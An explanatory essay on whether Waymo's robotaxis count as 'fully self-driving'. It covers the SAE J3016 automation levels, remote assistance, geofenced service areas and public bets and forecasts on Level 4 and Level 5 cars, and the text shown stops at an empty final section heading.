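# What counts as a fully self-driving car

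## What do the levels of driving automation measure?

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat in Austin, Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and other American cities. Passengers order one through an app. According to Axios' *Go your own Way-mo* (2026), the car won't move until the passenger buckles up, and the back right seat gives a good view of the steering wheel turning by itself. Passengers may not sit behind the wheel, and if one of them touches it, rider support comes on and asks them to stop. An Axios reporter who took two rides in Austin found that by the second it already felt normal (*What you can expect from a driverless Waymo ride*, 2026).

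Waymo's driverless service is limited to certain areas, though, and remote staff sometimes assist the cars. According to Waymo's *Fully autonomous FAQs*, the company offers driverless rides only within its current service areas, where the cars use a detailed 3D map. In Axios' *What it's like to ride in a Waymo robotaxi* (2025), a reporter describes a ride during which the car stopped unexpectedly and the rear screen displayed a message that remote specialists were monitoring the issue. The car was moving again in less than 30 seconds. Waymo explains in *Advice, not control* (2026) that these staff do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. They answer requests from the driving system with advice, which the system can use or reject.

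Whether such a car is "fully self-driving" depends on what the phrase means. People usually look for a definition in the levels of driving automation, a scale from 0 to 5 that the engineering association SAE International first published in 2014 in its standard J3016. Waymo's safety research puts its system at Level 4, as Engadget's *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* notes. The levels record how a system's maker has divided the work of driving between the machine and a human, and whether the system has limits on where and when it works, so Level 4 does not mean that a car is four-fifths of the way to being self-driving.

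SAE International wrote the current edition of J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). No newer edition had appeared by autumn 2026. ISO's equivalent text, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), has a different number and is still in its first edition. A successor is in preparation. The German standards body DIN lists a joint ISO and SAE project that began in August 2023, and its British counterpart, BSI, marks the 2021 text as current but under review.

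### The parts of driving

J3016 starts from the *driving task* (in full, the "dynamic driving task"), which is everything a driver does in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic. SAE International lists six subtasks:

- steering
- accelerating and braking
- monitoring the surroundings, which means detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events and preparing to respond
- carrying out the response
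- planning manoeuvres
- making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn, signals and gestures

The list does not include deciding whether, when or where to travel. A Waymo passenger who enters a destination is not driving in this sense, just as a taxi passenger who gives the driver an address is not.

The two middle subtasks, monitoring and responding, account for most of the difference between levels. Many ordinary cars can hold a lane and keep their distance, but noticing that something has fallen off the truck ahead and dealing with it every time is much harder.

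A system's *operating domain*, called the "operational design domain" in the standard, is the set of conditions its maker designed it for. These can include places, types of road, speeds, weather, hours of the day and the presence of lane markings. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that runs only inside a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. The mapped boundary around a Waymo service area, or *geofence*, is one part of a domain. All the conditions must be met at once, so a car can leave its domain while still on the same street if the weather gets bad enough.

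*Fallback* is the response when this happens or when a part breaks. A human who performs the fallback may take over and drive on, or may stop the vehicle. An automated system performs it by reaching a *safe stop*, which SAE International calls a "minimal risk condition" and defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Depending on the fault and the road, the car may pull onto the shoulder, return to its depot or stop in its lane. Waymo warns its passengers that a car may pull over "or, if necessary, stop in the road". A car stopped in a lane with moving traffic is still a hazard, but a smaller one than a moving car that can no longer drive properly.

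SAE International treats driving and fallback as separate abilities. A system can be good at driving but incapable of fallback, and Level 3 of the six levels is for such systems.

### The six levels

The table shows who does what at each level while the system is switched on.

| Level and SAE name | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Operating domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
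| 0: No Driving Automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: Driver Assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2: Partial Driving Automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3: Conditional Driving Automation | System | System | A person on standby | Limited |
| 4: High Driving Automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5: Full Driving Automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

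Level 0 includes more technology than its name suggests. A car whose only driver assistance is automatic emergency braking is at Level 0, because the braking is momentary and the levels count only sustained performance of the driving task. Conventional cruise control is also Level 0, since it holds a speed without responding to anything outside the car. The standard example of Level 1, where the system handles either speed or steering and the human does the rest, is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a gap to the vehicle in front.

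At Level 2 the system controls both steering and speed, and people are most often mistaken about who is driving at this level. The system detects and responds to some events on the road but cannot recognise others, so the human is still the driver and has to watch all the time. In *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (Brooke and Visnic, 2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, gave Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise as examples. Drivers can use Super Cruise with their hands off the wheel, but it is still a Level 2 system because it does not guarantee a warning when something goes wrong. For that reason, it uses a camera to check that the driver is paying attention.

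From Level 3 upwards the system performs the whole driving task, and SAE International calls it an *automated driving system*. A typical Level 3 feature drives in slow traffic on a motorway. The person in the driver's seat can stop watching the road but must be ready to respond when the system requests it. SAE International compares this readiness to hearing a fire alarm, which a person can notice without monitoring it.

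Levels 3 and 4 differ in who performs the fallback. A Level 3 system may rely on a human for it, while a Level 4 system must always be able to reach a safe stop by itself. Some Level 3 systems can pull over unaided when there is a clear shoulder, but, as Wendling pointed out, a failure might happen on a bridge that has none. A system that can stop safely in most of these situations but needs a human in the others is still Level 3. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, explains that you may need to drive at Level 3 to maintain safety, but at Level 4 only to reach your destination. A Level 4 taxi with no place for a human driver therefore can't reach some destinations.

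Levels 4 and 5 have the same division of work and differ only in whether the operating domain has limits. A Level 5 system must be able to drive anywhere in its region of the world, in any conditions that a typically skilled human driver could reasonably manage. SAE International excuses a Level 5 car from finishing a trip in a white-out snowstorm, on glare ice or on flooded roads, provided that it reaches a safe stop and waits. A car that could drive on every American road would still count as Level 5 if only the law or its maker's business plans kept it out of Canada.

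Neither Level 4 nor Level 5 requires a car to drive through a flood, so floods are a poor test of the difference between them. Engadget's example of the limits of Level 4 is a flood from May 2026, when Waymo cars encountered flooded roads in Atlanta and San Antonio and the company suspended or restricted some of its operations. Waymo's cars are Level 4 rather than Level 5 because they operate only within its service areas, even when roads elsewhere are dry and passable.

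### One failure at four levels

Suppose that one of the car's computers fails in the middle of a trip.

In a Level 2 car, the driver should already be watching the road. The feature may shut itself off with or without a warning on the dashboard, and the driver must then take over all the steering, braking and accelerating immediately. The definition of Level 2 doesn't require the car to do anything further.

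A Level 3 car sends a request to take over to the person on standby, who may be doing something else, such as writing an email. It must then keep driving for at least several seconds, perhaps at a lower speed, while that person prepares to take control. Wendling told Brooke and Visnic that the car has to deal with anything urgent before it hands over, since it makes no sense to give a human control in the middle of an emergency. After that, the human decides whether to drive on or stop. The car may have a back-up function that stops it in its lane if the human has fallen asleep, but the definition of Level 3 does not require one.

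When something fails in a Level 4 car, nobody on board has to do anything or even be awake. The system switches to a second computer, which brings the car to a safe stop. In one of SAE International's examples, the car turns on its hazard lights, parks on the shoulder and calls for help.

A Level 5 car does the same thing as the Level 4 car, but its maker must have prepared for the failure on any road that a human could drive, such as a mountain pass in light snow. The maker of the Level 4 car had to prepare only for the roads and weather in the car's domain.

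Even a Level 4 or 5 system cannot handle all of its own failures. If the second computer or the back-up power also fails, the system can no longer perform the fallback. Some vehicles have a separate function that stops them in place when this happens. SAE International regards such failures as rare and catastrophic and leaves them outside the scheme.

The Level 4 car did not have to finish the trip in any of these cases. Level 4 requires a safe stop, so a car that strands its passengers on the shoulder has still met the definition. Waymo tells customers that a mechanical problem, a flat tyre or a collision can interrupt a ride, in which case the company sends someone to help. Critics who say that a car needing rescue is not fully self-driving may be right, but they are using a definition other than Level 4. The same is true of critics who object to remote advice, which SAE International allows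 at Level 4 as long as the adviser does none of the real-time driving.

### What the label leaves open

The manufacturer assigns a car's level based on what it designed the system to do, rather than on test results. SAE International holds that no practical set of tests could determine the level conclusively. A prototype that its maker intends for Level 4 is at Level 4 even while a safety driver supervises it and intervenes when necessary. A Level 5 system would also stay at Level 5 if it met one road that it couldn't handle.

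Companies still can't pick whichever level they like. A system designed to rely on a remote person to perform the fallback, even occasionally, is Level 3. *Driving Automation Definitions* describes a level, together with its operating domain, as a promise that the developer makes to the public, which seems right. The promise can be false, though Wendling thought a company that claimed Level 3 for a Level 2 product would face serious liability and rivals eager to expose it. To check the promise, an outsider has to look at how the cars and their staff work.

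A second problem is that the levels use one scale for both the human's role and the range of conditions in which the system works. SAE International acknowledges that the two are independent ("orthogonal") and says it merged them for simplicity. As a result, a higher level is not necessarily harder to achieve. Driverless airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades, on closed tracks with barriers to keep everything else out. A Level 3 system that can handle mixed traffic on open roads in bad weather is a much greater technical achievement. SAE International therefore describes the levels as names for categories, without implying that Level 4 is better than Level 3, and asks people to state the operating domain along with the level. An airport shuttle and a Waymo are both at Level 4, but people rarely debate whether the shuttle is a self-driving car.

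The levels also generally apply to features, not whole cars. One car might offer Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 motorway assistant and Level 4 valet parking, and its level at any moment is the level of the feature in use. The distinction hardly matters for a driverless taxi, because one system does all the driving.

The J3016 levels also don't measure safety. SAE International calls J3016 a convention for classifying systems, which imposes no requirements and implies no judgement about performance. Two taxi companies could both run Level 4 services even if one crashed ten times as often as the other, because both systems would still do all the driving in their domains and perform their own fallback. So Waymo's operation at Level 4 is not evidence that its cars are safe, and a bad crash would not by itself show that they were not at Level 4. The levels don't determine legal responsibility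 either, because the roles in J3016 are technical.

### Are the levels a good guide for the public?

Many specialists think the levels are a poor guide for consumers. Philip Koopman, who has worked on automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University for more than 25 years, says they are arguably the wrong description for anyone except the engineers who design the systems. In *We're Using the Wrong Tools to Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation*, Koopman (2021) argues that a scheme for consumers has to be clear from a single picture, which J3016 is not. He proposed sorting vehicles by who is responsible for driving and for safety, because that is what a person in the car needs to know.

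Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, collected a longer list of complaints. People read the numbers as a ranking, whether or not they were meant as one. Suppliers advertise "L2+" systems, which suggests something close to Level 3, though the driver must still watch the road. And because the levels merge role and range, it is hard to see what the human must do at a given level. Kim and colleagues' evidence is limited to a three-hour workshop with seven experts in 2023 and a selection of media stories, advertisements and owners' manuals, which is enough to show what kinds of confusion arise but not how common they are. They also cite an earlier survey in which 92% of European consumers believed that they could already buy a self-driving car, when not even a Level 3 car was on sale there. This belief is hard to attribute to the levels, since product names containing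 "pilot" are at least as likely a cause, and the manuals they checked for several Level 2 systems don't mention the levels at all.

Wendling responded to the critics in the interview with Brooke and Visnic. She said that J3016 is a convention that could have been different but is comprehensive and consistent, and that without it people would lack the language to have the argument. She rejected "Level 2-Plus" ("There are no in-betweens!") and called J3016 an engineering standard that is "not really aimed at the general public", who have a simplified chart instead. SAE International's *SAE updates J3016 automated driving graphic* (2019) introduced a version of that chart, meant to make the levels clearer to consumers.

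The first part of this reply seems right, since a shared vocabulary is worth having even if it is awkward. The second part is weaker, because J3016's guiding principles include being useful in "media, and public discourse". Wendling also conceded that the chart's designers had found no correct way to show the task of watching the road and responding to it. That task separates a Level 2 car, whose driver must pay attention, from a Level 3 car, whose driver need not. This difference is probably the most important thing for a buyer to know about these systems.

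Kim and colleagues admit that devising a clearly better scheme than the levels is "far from straightforward". One of their suggestions is to give the public four plain categories (manual driving, assisted driving, supervised automation and unsupervised automation) and to describe the operating domain separately. A Waymo ride would presumably count as unsupervised automation, as would a ride in any future car that could drive everywhere. A Waymo seems one step short of fully self-driving partly because SAE International put the human's role and where the car can drive on a single scale.

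## What do people mean by "fully self-driving"?

J3016 gives the name "full" to Level 5 alone, yet Waymo, whose cars are at Level 4, describes its technology as "fully autonomous". Both uses make sense, because people have at least five different things in mind when they say that a car fully drives itself:

- Nobody in the car has to drive, or be ready to drive, within its operating domain.
- The car can drive anywhere that a person can.
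- The car needs no help from people outside it.
- The car is at least as safe as a human driver in all conditions.
- A company, and not a person in the car, answers for the driving.

A Waymo clearly has the first property and clearly lacks the second. The other three are harder to judge.

### No driver needed within the operating domain

Waymo is the best-known user of this definition. In *New AP Stylebook Guidance Clarifies Language We Use About Self-Driving*, the company calls cars at both Level 4 and Level 5 "fully self-driving" because neither needs a human driver to operate safely. It adds "fully" to distinguish its cars from driver assistance and anything else at Levels 0 to 3. The word doesn't describe how many places the car can go.

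Waymo says it worries that people trust driver assistance too much. It cites an MIT survey in which people who heard "assist" in a feature's name weren't sure whether the car was assisting them or they were assisting the car. If the main danger is a driver who stops watching the road too early, the most important distinction is whether a car needs a driver to watch the road. A Waymo doesn't need one on any road where it operates.

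Waymo also cites the Associated Press, whose stylebook many American journalists follow. As Waymo quotes it, AP tells reporters to write "partially automated" instead of "semi-autonomous", which implies that driver assistance systems can drive themselves. AP uses "autonomous" for vehicles that can monitor the road and drive "for all or part of a trip without human supervision", and accepts "self-driving" as a synonym. This wording doesn't require a car to work everywhere, so a Waymo qualifies.

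AP's wording, as quoted, doesn't define "fully", and it seems to include cars that Waymo would exclude. A Level 3 car that drives through a traffic jam while its owner writes an email is driving without supervision for part of a trip. Waymo groups Level 3 with cars whose drivers must keep their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but J3016 doesn't define Level 3 that way. The AP guidance is good support for calling a Waymo self-driving, but it isn't evidence for or against adding "fully".

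The weakness of this definition is that a domain can be tiny. An airport shuttle on a closed track needs no driver within its domain, so it would also count as fully self-driving.

### Anywhere a person can drive

SAE International rejects Waymo's use of "full", though without naming the company. J3016 gives the example of low-speed Level 4 vehicles in a geofenced city centre and says that calling them "fully automated" is "incorrect and should be avoided". SAE International's reason is that, for someone who can't drive, only a Level 5 car would meet all the needs that an ordinary car meets for someone who can. On this view, "full" describes how completely the car replaces a human driver in a person's life.

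Marc Ashton of the Foundation for Blind Children, a Waymo partner, drew the opposite conclusion about blind passengers. In Waymo's *Why you'll hear us saying fully autonomous driving tech from now on* (January 2021), he says that the cars let the foundation's clients travel "just as independently as their sighted peers". That may well be true within a service area, but a sighted person with a car can also visit a relative outside it, while a blind passenger who relies on Waymo can't.

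Car industry analysts often use the stricter meaning too. Jeremy Carlson of S&P Global Mobility described Level 5 as "essentially perfect replication of human driving", and the firm forecast that no cars sold to the public would have it before 2035. "Perfect" is too strong, since J3016 requires only what a typically skilled driver could reasonably manage, but Carlson's other phrase, "anywhere and everywhere a human driver can go", is close to the standard.

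Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has long argued that a geofenced system is not a general solution to driving. In 2019 he told investors that Tesla would have a million cars on the road the next year with self-driving hardware, reliable enough that "no one needs to pay attention". Brooks's *AGI Has Been Delayed* quotes a passage in which the journalist Victor Luckerson took this to mean Level 5. Musk's words don't strictly imply that, because nobody needs to pay attention in a Level 4 car either, but he was talking about cars that people would own and take wherever they liked, which points to Level 5.

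That is also the best argument for Musk's position. A taxi company can choose which trips to offer, but a car's owner wants to go to work, to the mountains and to another state, and a car that can do only some of this still needs a licensed driver and a steering wheel. Tesla's own taxi service began on a much smaller scale, however, with nearly a dozen cars in downtown Austin in June 2025, according to Fortune (2025).

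### No help from outside

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who led a research group at MIT, has argued for years that outside help matters in judging whether a car is self-driving. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) recalls that in 2018 a self-driving car meant one that went wherever its passengers told it to go "with no further human control inputs". Driverless taxis rely on remote staff when they get into situations they can't handle. Brooks writes that their operation looks like Level 4 to an outside observer, but "it is somewhat less than that in reality".

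This is wrong as a reading of J3016, which allows remote advice even at Level 5. Brooks's argument is stronger when applied to what companies led people to expect. They promised a family car that needed nobody, and taxis that would be cheap because they had no driver to pay. Remote staff reduce that saving, and Brooks expects profitability to depend on how often humans intervene. Koopman goes further and argues that some of what the remote assistants do is driving.

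It is unclear what should count as "help". Brooks also includes the people who clean the cars and plug them in, and the gig workers whom Waymo pays around $20, through an app named Honk, for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. A human taxi driver would do these jobs too. They affect the cost of a ride, but they aren't part of the driving task, just as a human driver who relies on a mechanic is still driving. The definition is most plausible if it covers only help with decisions on the road.

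### At least as safe as a human

J3016 has no safety threshold, but people who have to decide whether a car "really" drives itself tend to add one. *Will we conclude Tesla launched level 4 robotaxis in summer 2025?* (2025), a question on the play-money forecasting site Manifold, treats human-level safety as a lower bound for Level 4, so a car that did all the driving itself but crashed much more often than people do would not count.

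People add such a bound because anybody can take the driver out of a car that isn't ready, and a small fleet may avoid crashes for a long time by luck. Manifold lists this as one possible explanation for the empty driver's seats in Austin, since Tesla may be driving so few miles that it can take the risk. It gives rough figures for human drivers of one death per 100 million miles and one non-fatal crash per half million miles. At that non-fatal crash rate, an average driver has about an 82% chance of covering 100,000 miles without a crash. A car that crashed five times as often would still have a 37% chance, so a clean record over that distance is weak evidence of safety.

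The word "driving" seems to require some minimum competence, since a car with a brick on its accelerator is not driving itself. It is less clear whether a car must drive as well as an average human, because people can drive badly and still be driving, as a learner who hits a gatepost is.

The strictest definition requires human-level driving in all conditions, as in Manifold's question *Will Level 5 self driving cars be available by (YEAR)?*. A Waymo can't meet this definition, however rarely it crashes, because it doesn't drive in some conditions.

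### A company that answers for the driving

Under the last definition, a car fully drives itself when nobody in it can be at fault for how it drives. Koopman's proposal to sort vehicles by who is responsible for driving and for safety leads to this definition. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, reasoned similarly in 2026 when it approved the supervised version of Tesla's system. According to a translation posted by a commenter on the Manifold page, RDW states that a car with this system "is not self-driving" and that "the driver remains responsible". RDW mentions this responsibility alongside the system's technical classification as driver assistance, so it may regard one as a consequence of the other.

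This definition appeals to the person in the car because it settles whether they can sleep, drink or read without risking a fine or a lawsuit. Its drawback is that responsibility can change while the car stays the same. If a manufacturer promised to pay for every crash in its Level 2 cars, their drivers would still have to watch the road. SAE International separates legal responsibility from what the car can do. It lists serving as the "responsible agent" towards police and other authorities among the jobs of whoever runs a driverless fleet, but this doesn't settle who is liable after a crash.

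### "Self-driving", "autonomous" and "cooperative"

Waymo used to prefer the term "fully self-driving", but in January 2021 it announced that it would stop using "self-driving" and say "fully autonomous" instead. It explained that some carmakers were using "self-driving" for driver assistance, which could lead people to take their hands off the wheel. Waymo didn't name any company, but Tesla was already selling a system called "Full Self-Driving". Waymo also renamed its public education campaign from Let's Talk Self-Driving to Let's Talk Autonomous Driving.

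SAE International's J3016 standard advises against the term "self-driving" because its meaning depends on unstated assumptions about what driving is and who the driver is. Some people use it when no driver is present, others when no human is performing the driving task, and others when a system is performing any part of the task. The third meaning would include a car with adaptive cruise control. A Waymo with only passengers on board is self-driving in all three senses.

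Researchers in robotics and artificial intelligence used "autonomous" for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions on their own, but the word later came to mean more or less the same as "automated". Some people now reserve it for Level 5, while some American states use it in law for roughly Level 3 and above. SAE International adds that autonomy in law means self-government, and that no car is self-governing because even the most advanced system follows its users' commands.

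SAE International objects to the word "autonomous" mainly because it doesn't make clear whether a vehicle depends on communication or cooperation with outside entities. SAE says that systems that do "should be considered cooperative rather than autonomous".

The standard's wording covers outside entities in general, which surely includes a remote assistant who advises the car. The committee may have been thinking of cars that receive information from other vehicles or from the road, though, since the standard's example of what a vehicle might depend on others for is "data acquisition and collection".

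It is harder to say whether the car depends on the assistant. A Level 4 system performs its own fallback, so the car shouldn't need an assistant to avoid a crash. But it does need one to finish some trips, since J3016 defines remote assistance as help that lets a trip continue when the system has met a situation "it cannot manage". SAE International's remark concerns dependence for "important functionality", and taking passengers to their destination is one of a taxi's most important functions. On the most natural reading, then, a Waymo is cooperative, and "autonomous", the more exact term the company adopted in 2021 to replace the vague but accurate "self-driving", doesn't quite fit its cars.

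A cooperative system can still be at Level 4 or 5. By an equally strict standard, few human drivers are autonomous, since they follow navigation apps, ask passengers to check a blind spot and obey police officers who wave them through a red light. SAE International says that an officer who announces over a loudspeaker that cars should ignore a stop sign is not driving them. Human drivers, however, mostly rely on whoever happens to be around, while Waymo employs people to respond to its cars. That difference is a good reason to avoid the word "autonomous", but a weak reason to deny that the car drives itself.

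SAE International also strongly discourages the word "control" because it has so many technical, legal and everyday meanings. Waymo uses the word in the title of its 2026 account of its remote staff, *Advice, not control*.

### When money or reputation is at stake

People who bet on self-driving cars have to write down what they mean. The table compares two bets on Level 5, one on Level 4 and a prediction by Brooks with a date attached. The first bet is described in *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet* by Jeff Atwood, a co-founder of the programmers' site Stack Overflow, who made it with John Carmack, one of the programmers behind the game *Doom*.

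| Bet or prediction | Is a limited area acceptable? | Is remote help acceptable? | Does a Waymo count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atwood and Carmack: Level 5 by 2030 | Not as a limit on what the car can do | Unclear | No |
| Brooks: driverless taxis in a major US city, no earlier than 2032 | Yes | The 2018 wording is silent; Brooks now objects to it | Partly |
| Manifold: Level 4 Tesla taxis in summer 2025 | Yes, if it is big enough for a taxi service | Advice, but not remote driving | Yes, as the benchmark |
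| Manifold: Level 5, year by year | No | No | No |

Carmack wins $10,000 for a charity of his choice if "completely autonomous self-driving cars meeting SAE J3016 level 5" are commercially available to passengers in major cities by 1 January 2030. Atwood, who thinks everyone underestimates the problem, is betting against him. For the bet, a major city is any of the ten most populous in the United States. Waymo already carries passengers in several of them, including Los Angeles and Phoenix, but its service is Level 4 and so doesn't meet the bet's terms.

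The terms still leave room for an argument in 2030. Suppose a company's taxi could drive on any American road but offers rides only in Houston, because the customers are there. Carmack would have a strong claim, since J3016 allows limits that exist purely for business reasons. It is unclear whether the taxi could sometimes ask a remote person for advice. Atwood's terms require "zero human attention or interaction" during the journey. The sentence before that one is about the passenger, which suggests that the rule is too, but this isn't explicit, and the reference to Level 5 doesn't settle the question because J3016 allows remote assistants at that level. Weather could also cause a dispute. The bet makes exceptions only for natural disasters and emergencies, whereas J3016 excuses anything that a typical driver couldn't manage, and a road covered in glare ice may be neither a disaster nor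 an emergency.

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a list of dated predictions, with no money at stake, and promised to mark them every year until 2050. One was that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, "even in a restricted geographical area". In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date. He created a new category, "hemming and hawing", instead of marking the prediction wrong. The category is for cases in which a technology seems to have arrived but undisclosed humans are making it work.

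Brooks bases the verdict on the humans in the loop and on Waymo being less flexible than a human driver about where it stops. After two dozen rides in 2025, he complained that it rarely dropped him right at his house. Where the car stops bears directly on the word "arbitrary". Counting the humans in the loop adds a condition that the 2018 prediction didn't contain, which lets him avoid an eight-year error. The claim that the companies "never disclose" these people is also too strong, since Waymo has published accounts of what its remote staff do.

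He was harsher about an easier milestone, a driverless taxi service with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours. He had expected it no earlier than 2021, and in January 2024 he ruled that it still hadn't happened. Cruise, General Motors' now defunct taxi company, had admitted that humans intervened a few percent of the time, and Brooks assumed the same of Waymo unless it clearly stated otherwise. Yet he doesn't always apply this rule. He also predicted that such services wouldn't reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. To score that prediction, he counts Waymo's cities (five at the start of 2026, with five more promised) and calculates that the company would have to quintuple its total in 2027 to prove him wrong. Elsewhere in the scorecard he includes Waymo among the companies that have deployed "actual uncrewed self driving taxi services". To his credit, he publishes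 enough detail for readers to score the predictions differently.

Tesla's launch in Austin in June 2025 shows how much the wording of a rule can matter. The cars had an empty driver's seat and a Tesla employee in the passenger seat. Fortune reported $7.2 million in bets on the site Polymarket over whether the launch would meet its criteria. The rules, as Accrue reproduces them, allowed a person to watch for emergencies from inside the car or remotely, as long as nobody was physically positioned to take control or actively drove the car in normal operation. They also excluded services open only to invited testers.

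Electrek argued that the launch failed on both counts, because the employee had a finger on a kill switch and the service was by invitation only. The kill switch objection was debatable, since the rules expressly allowed someone on board for emergencies. The objection to invitations was clear-cut, though it had nothing to do with how well the car could drive. With hours left, the odds of a "yes" were close to zero.

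Two Manifold questions about the same launch used other criteria. *Will Robotaxis roll out in Austin as planned?* required at least Level 4 and no safety driver present, and it resolved "no" on 3 July. The longer-running question about Level 4 Teslas allowed an employee to be present, depending on what the button did. If it slammed on the brakes to prevent a crash, the employee was supervising and the car was below Level 4. If it only signaled the car to stop as soon as it safely could, the car was still doing the driving.

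This seems the best of the three rules because it follows J3016's distinction between performing the driving task and requesting something from the system that performs it. It is also the hardest to apply, since outsiders didn't know how the button worked. Manifold's question was still open in April 2026, and traders gave an 11% chance that Tesla had reached Level 4 by the deadline.

The newsletter post *We Regret To Inform You There Will Be No Tesla Robotaxis* predicts that Tesla won't launch that summer with "actual level 4 autonomy like Waymo has". The rules for judging this prediction allow a service area the size of a neighbourhood and let remote staff advise the cars but not drive them. They also quote a Waymo filing that describes an exception. In very limited circumstances, such as getting a car off a freeway lane and onto the shoulder, staff can move it remotely, very slowly and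 over a short distance. The post still uses Waymo as its benchmark for level 4 autonomy.

To count as Level 5 in the Manifold question, a car must never need human intervention, and ordinary consumers in the United States and Europe must be able to buy it for not much more than the price of an expensive car (about $200,000 in 2024). A taxi service in selected cities doesn't count. In mid-2025, traders gave roughly even odds of such a car by 2030.

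Forecasters have also become more careful with the word "fully". In *Fully autonomous self-driving cars by 2018?*, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, zavaindar (2015) treated fully autonomous cars as a single category. The community put the chance at 35%, and the answer was "no". A later Metaculus question covers Levels 3, 4 and 5 separately. It gives August 2029 for Level 5 and October 2020 for Level 4, though the Level 4 date appears to be a settled answer rather than a forecast. The most likely reason for that date is that Waymo opened its taxi service to the public in 2020.

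Even specifying a level may be too vague for a bet, because a Level 4 domain can be any size. Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Nathan Young* (2025), about a wager on the progress of Waymo and Tesla, lists another question that sets a minimum size. The question is whether Tesla will be the first company to reach one million cars at Level 4 "on over 90% of public roads" in the contiguous United States by 2037. A car that met this condition would fall short of Level 5, but its owner could take it almost anywhere.

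## Does driving only in certain areas rule a car out?

An airport shuttle on a closed track and a car that could drive on 90% of America's roads are both at Level 4. Many people would call the car fully self-driving, but few would say the same of the shuttle. If both reactions are right, being limited to certain areas doesn't by itself rule a car out. The answer must depend on how much the limit excludes, or why it exists.

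### The case for disqualification

Automation is trivial in a small enough domain. The designers of the airport shuttles removed the hard parts of driving instead of solving them, and if enough of those parts are removed, even a lift counts as a fully self-driving vehicle.

The word "fully" also suggests that nothing is missing, just as a full refund means all of the money. Whatever Waymo intends by the word, a listener could reasonably take it to mean that the car can do every kind of driving, and a car that can't leave town doesn't meet that description.

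The company can also move the boundary of the domain. If its cars drive into floods, it can remove the roads that flood, and the cars once again drive themselves everywhere they are supposed to. This is responsible, but it means the company can always make "fully self-driving within its domain" true again by shrinking the domain. The claim is informative only if outsiders know what the domain is and can see when it shrinks.

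### The case against

Human drivers have limits too. Some are licensed to drive only in daylight, and many others avoid snow or motorways, but people don't say that they only partly drive. Even a Level 5 car may stop and wait in conditions that no ordinary driver could manage.

The comparison with human drivers helps Waymo's case more on bad weather than on geofences, because people are limited mostly by conditions and seldom by place. Someone who learned to drive in Phoenix can drive in Tucson on the first visit, perhaps with a few wrong turns, without anyone preparing the city beforehand.

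A boundary on where a car drives may have nothing to do with its ability. A London black-cab driver has no licence to pick up passengers on the street in Manchester but can drive there perfectly well. SAE International notes that the limits of a system's operating domain generally reflect what the technology can do, but may also reflect business considerations such as revenue and managing risk. If the car could drive outside the boundary without modification once the law, customers and depots were in place there, the boundary is not evidence that the car falls short of full self-driving.

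A geofence also affects a taxi differently from a private car. One of SAE International's examples is a Level 4 feature that drives only on freeways, so the car's owner has to drive to the freeway and again after leaving it. A geofenced taxi either does all the driving or doesn't offer the trip, so "fully" is a fair description of every ride its passengers take.

### How a city joins the service area

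California has two regulators for driverless taxis, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the Public Utilities Commission. The DMV approved a large expansion by Waymo in 2025, and the commission approved it on 14 August 2026. According to *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026), the approvals cover the rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento, and Southern California from Los Angeles to the Mexican border. Waymo said it wouldn't launch everywhere at once and would concentrate on San Diego first.

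Waymo began accepting riders in San Diego at the start of September, after tens of thousands of people had signed up there and in Denver and Tampa, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). On 14 October, Waymo announced in *From the road* (2026) that anyone in San Diego could download the app and order a ride. By 17 November, it had expanded its San Diego service area by 80%, adding places such as La Jolla and University City, according to The Korea Daily's *Waymo San Diego* (2026).

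So the law didn't keep Waymo out of Sacramento that autumn. The reason may have been commercial, since cars and depots cost money, or the preparation that each city needs. Besides mapping, that preparation includes trials on a closed course and phased testing on public roads, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo's rapid growth in San Diego suggests that this preparation isn't a great obstacle, but it doesn't show that the cars could manage, as a person can, in a town that nobody had prepared for them.

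SAE International expects a Level 3 or 4 system to monitor its own limits and to prevent anyone from using it outside them. Level 1 and 2 systems don't have to, so a driver can switch on adaptive cruise control on a road it was never meant for. A taxi company can do most of this checking before the trip starts. Waymo offers rides only within its service areas, so a passenger should normally learn while booking if a trip falls outside them, and the car has no reason to drive up to the boundary. The owner of a Level 4 car that drives itself only on freeways might be asleep when the freeway ends. The car would alert the owner and, if nobody took over, bring itself to a safe stop.

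Weather and roadworks are harder to account for because they can change during a ride. A brief change doesn't necessarily put a car outside its domain, and SAE International leaves it to the system to determine when it can no longer continue. In one of SAE's examples, a Level 3 car drives through a stretch of faded lane markings for a while by using its map and following the vehicle ahead. When the markings disappear for longer, it prompts the human to take over. A Level 4 taxi can't rely on a human to take over, so it must find another route, wait or stop safely.

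Waymo can also shrink the domain of its whole fleet within a day. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator of car safety, describes an example. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The same day, the company used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads when the risk of flooding was higher. The filing doesn't list the roads or state how much rain triggers the controls, so passengers can't look up when a route will be unavailable.

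### Where a Waymo could drive in late 2026

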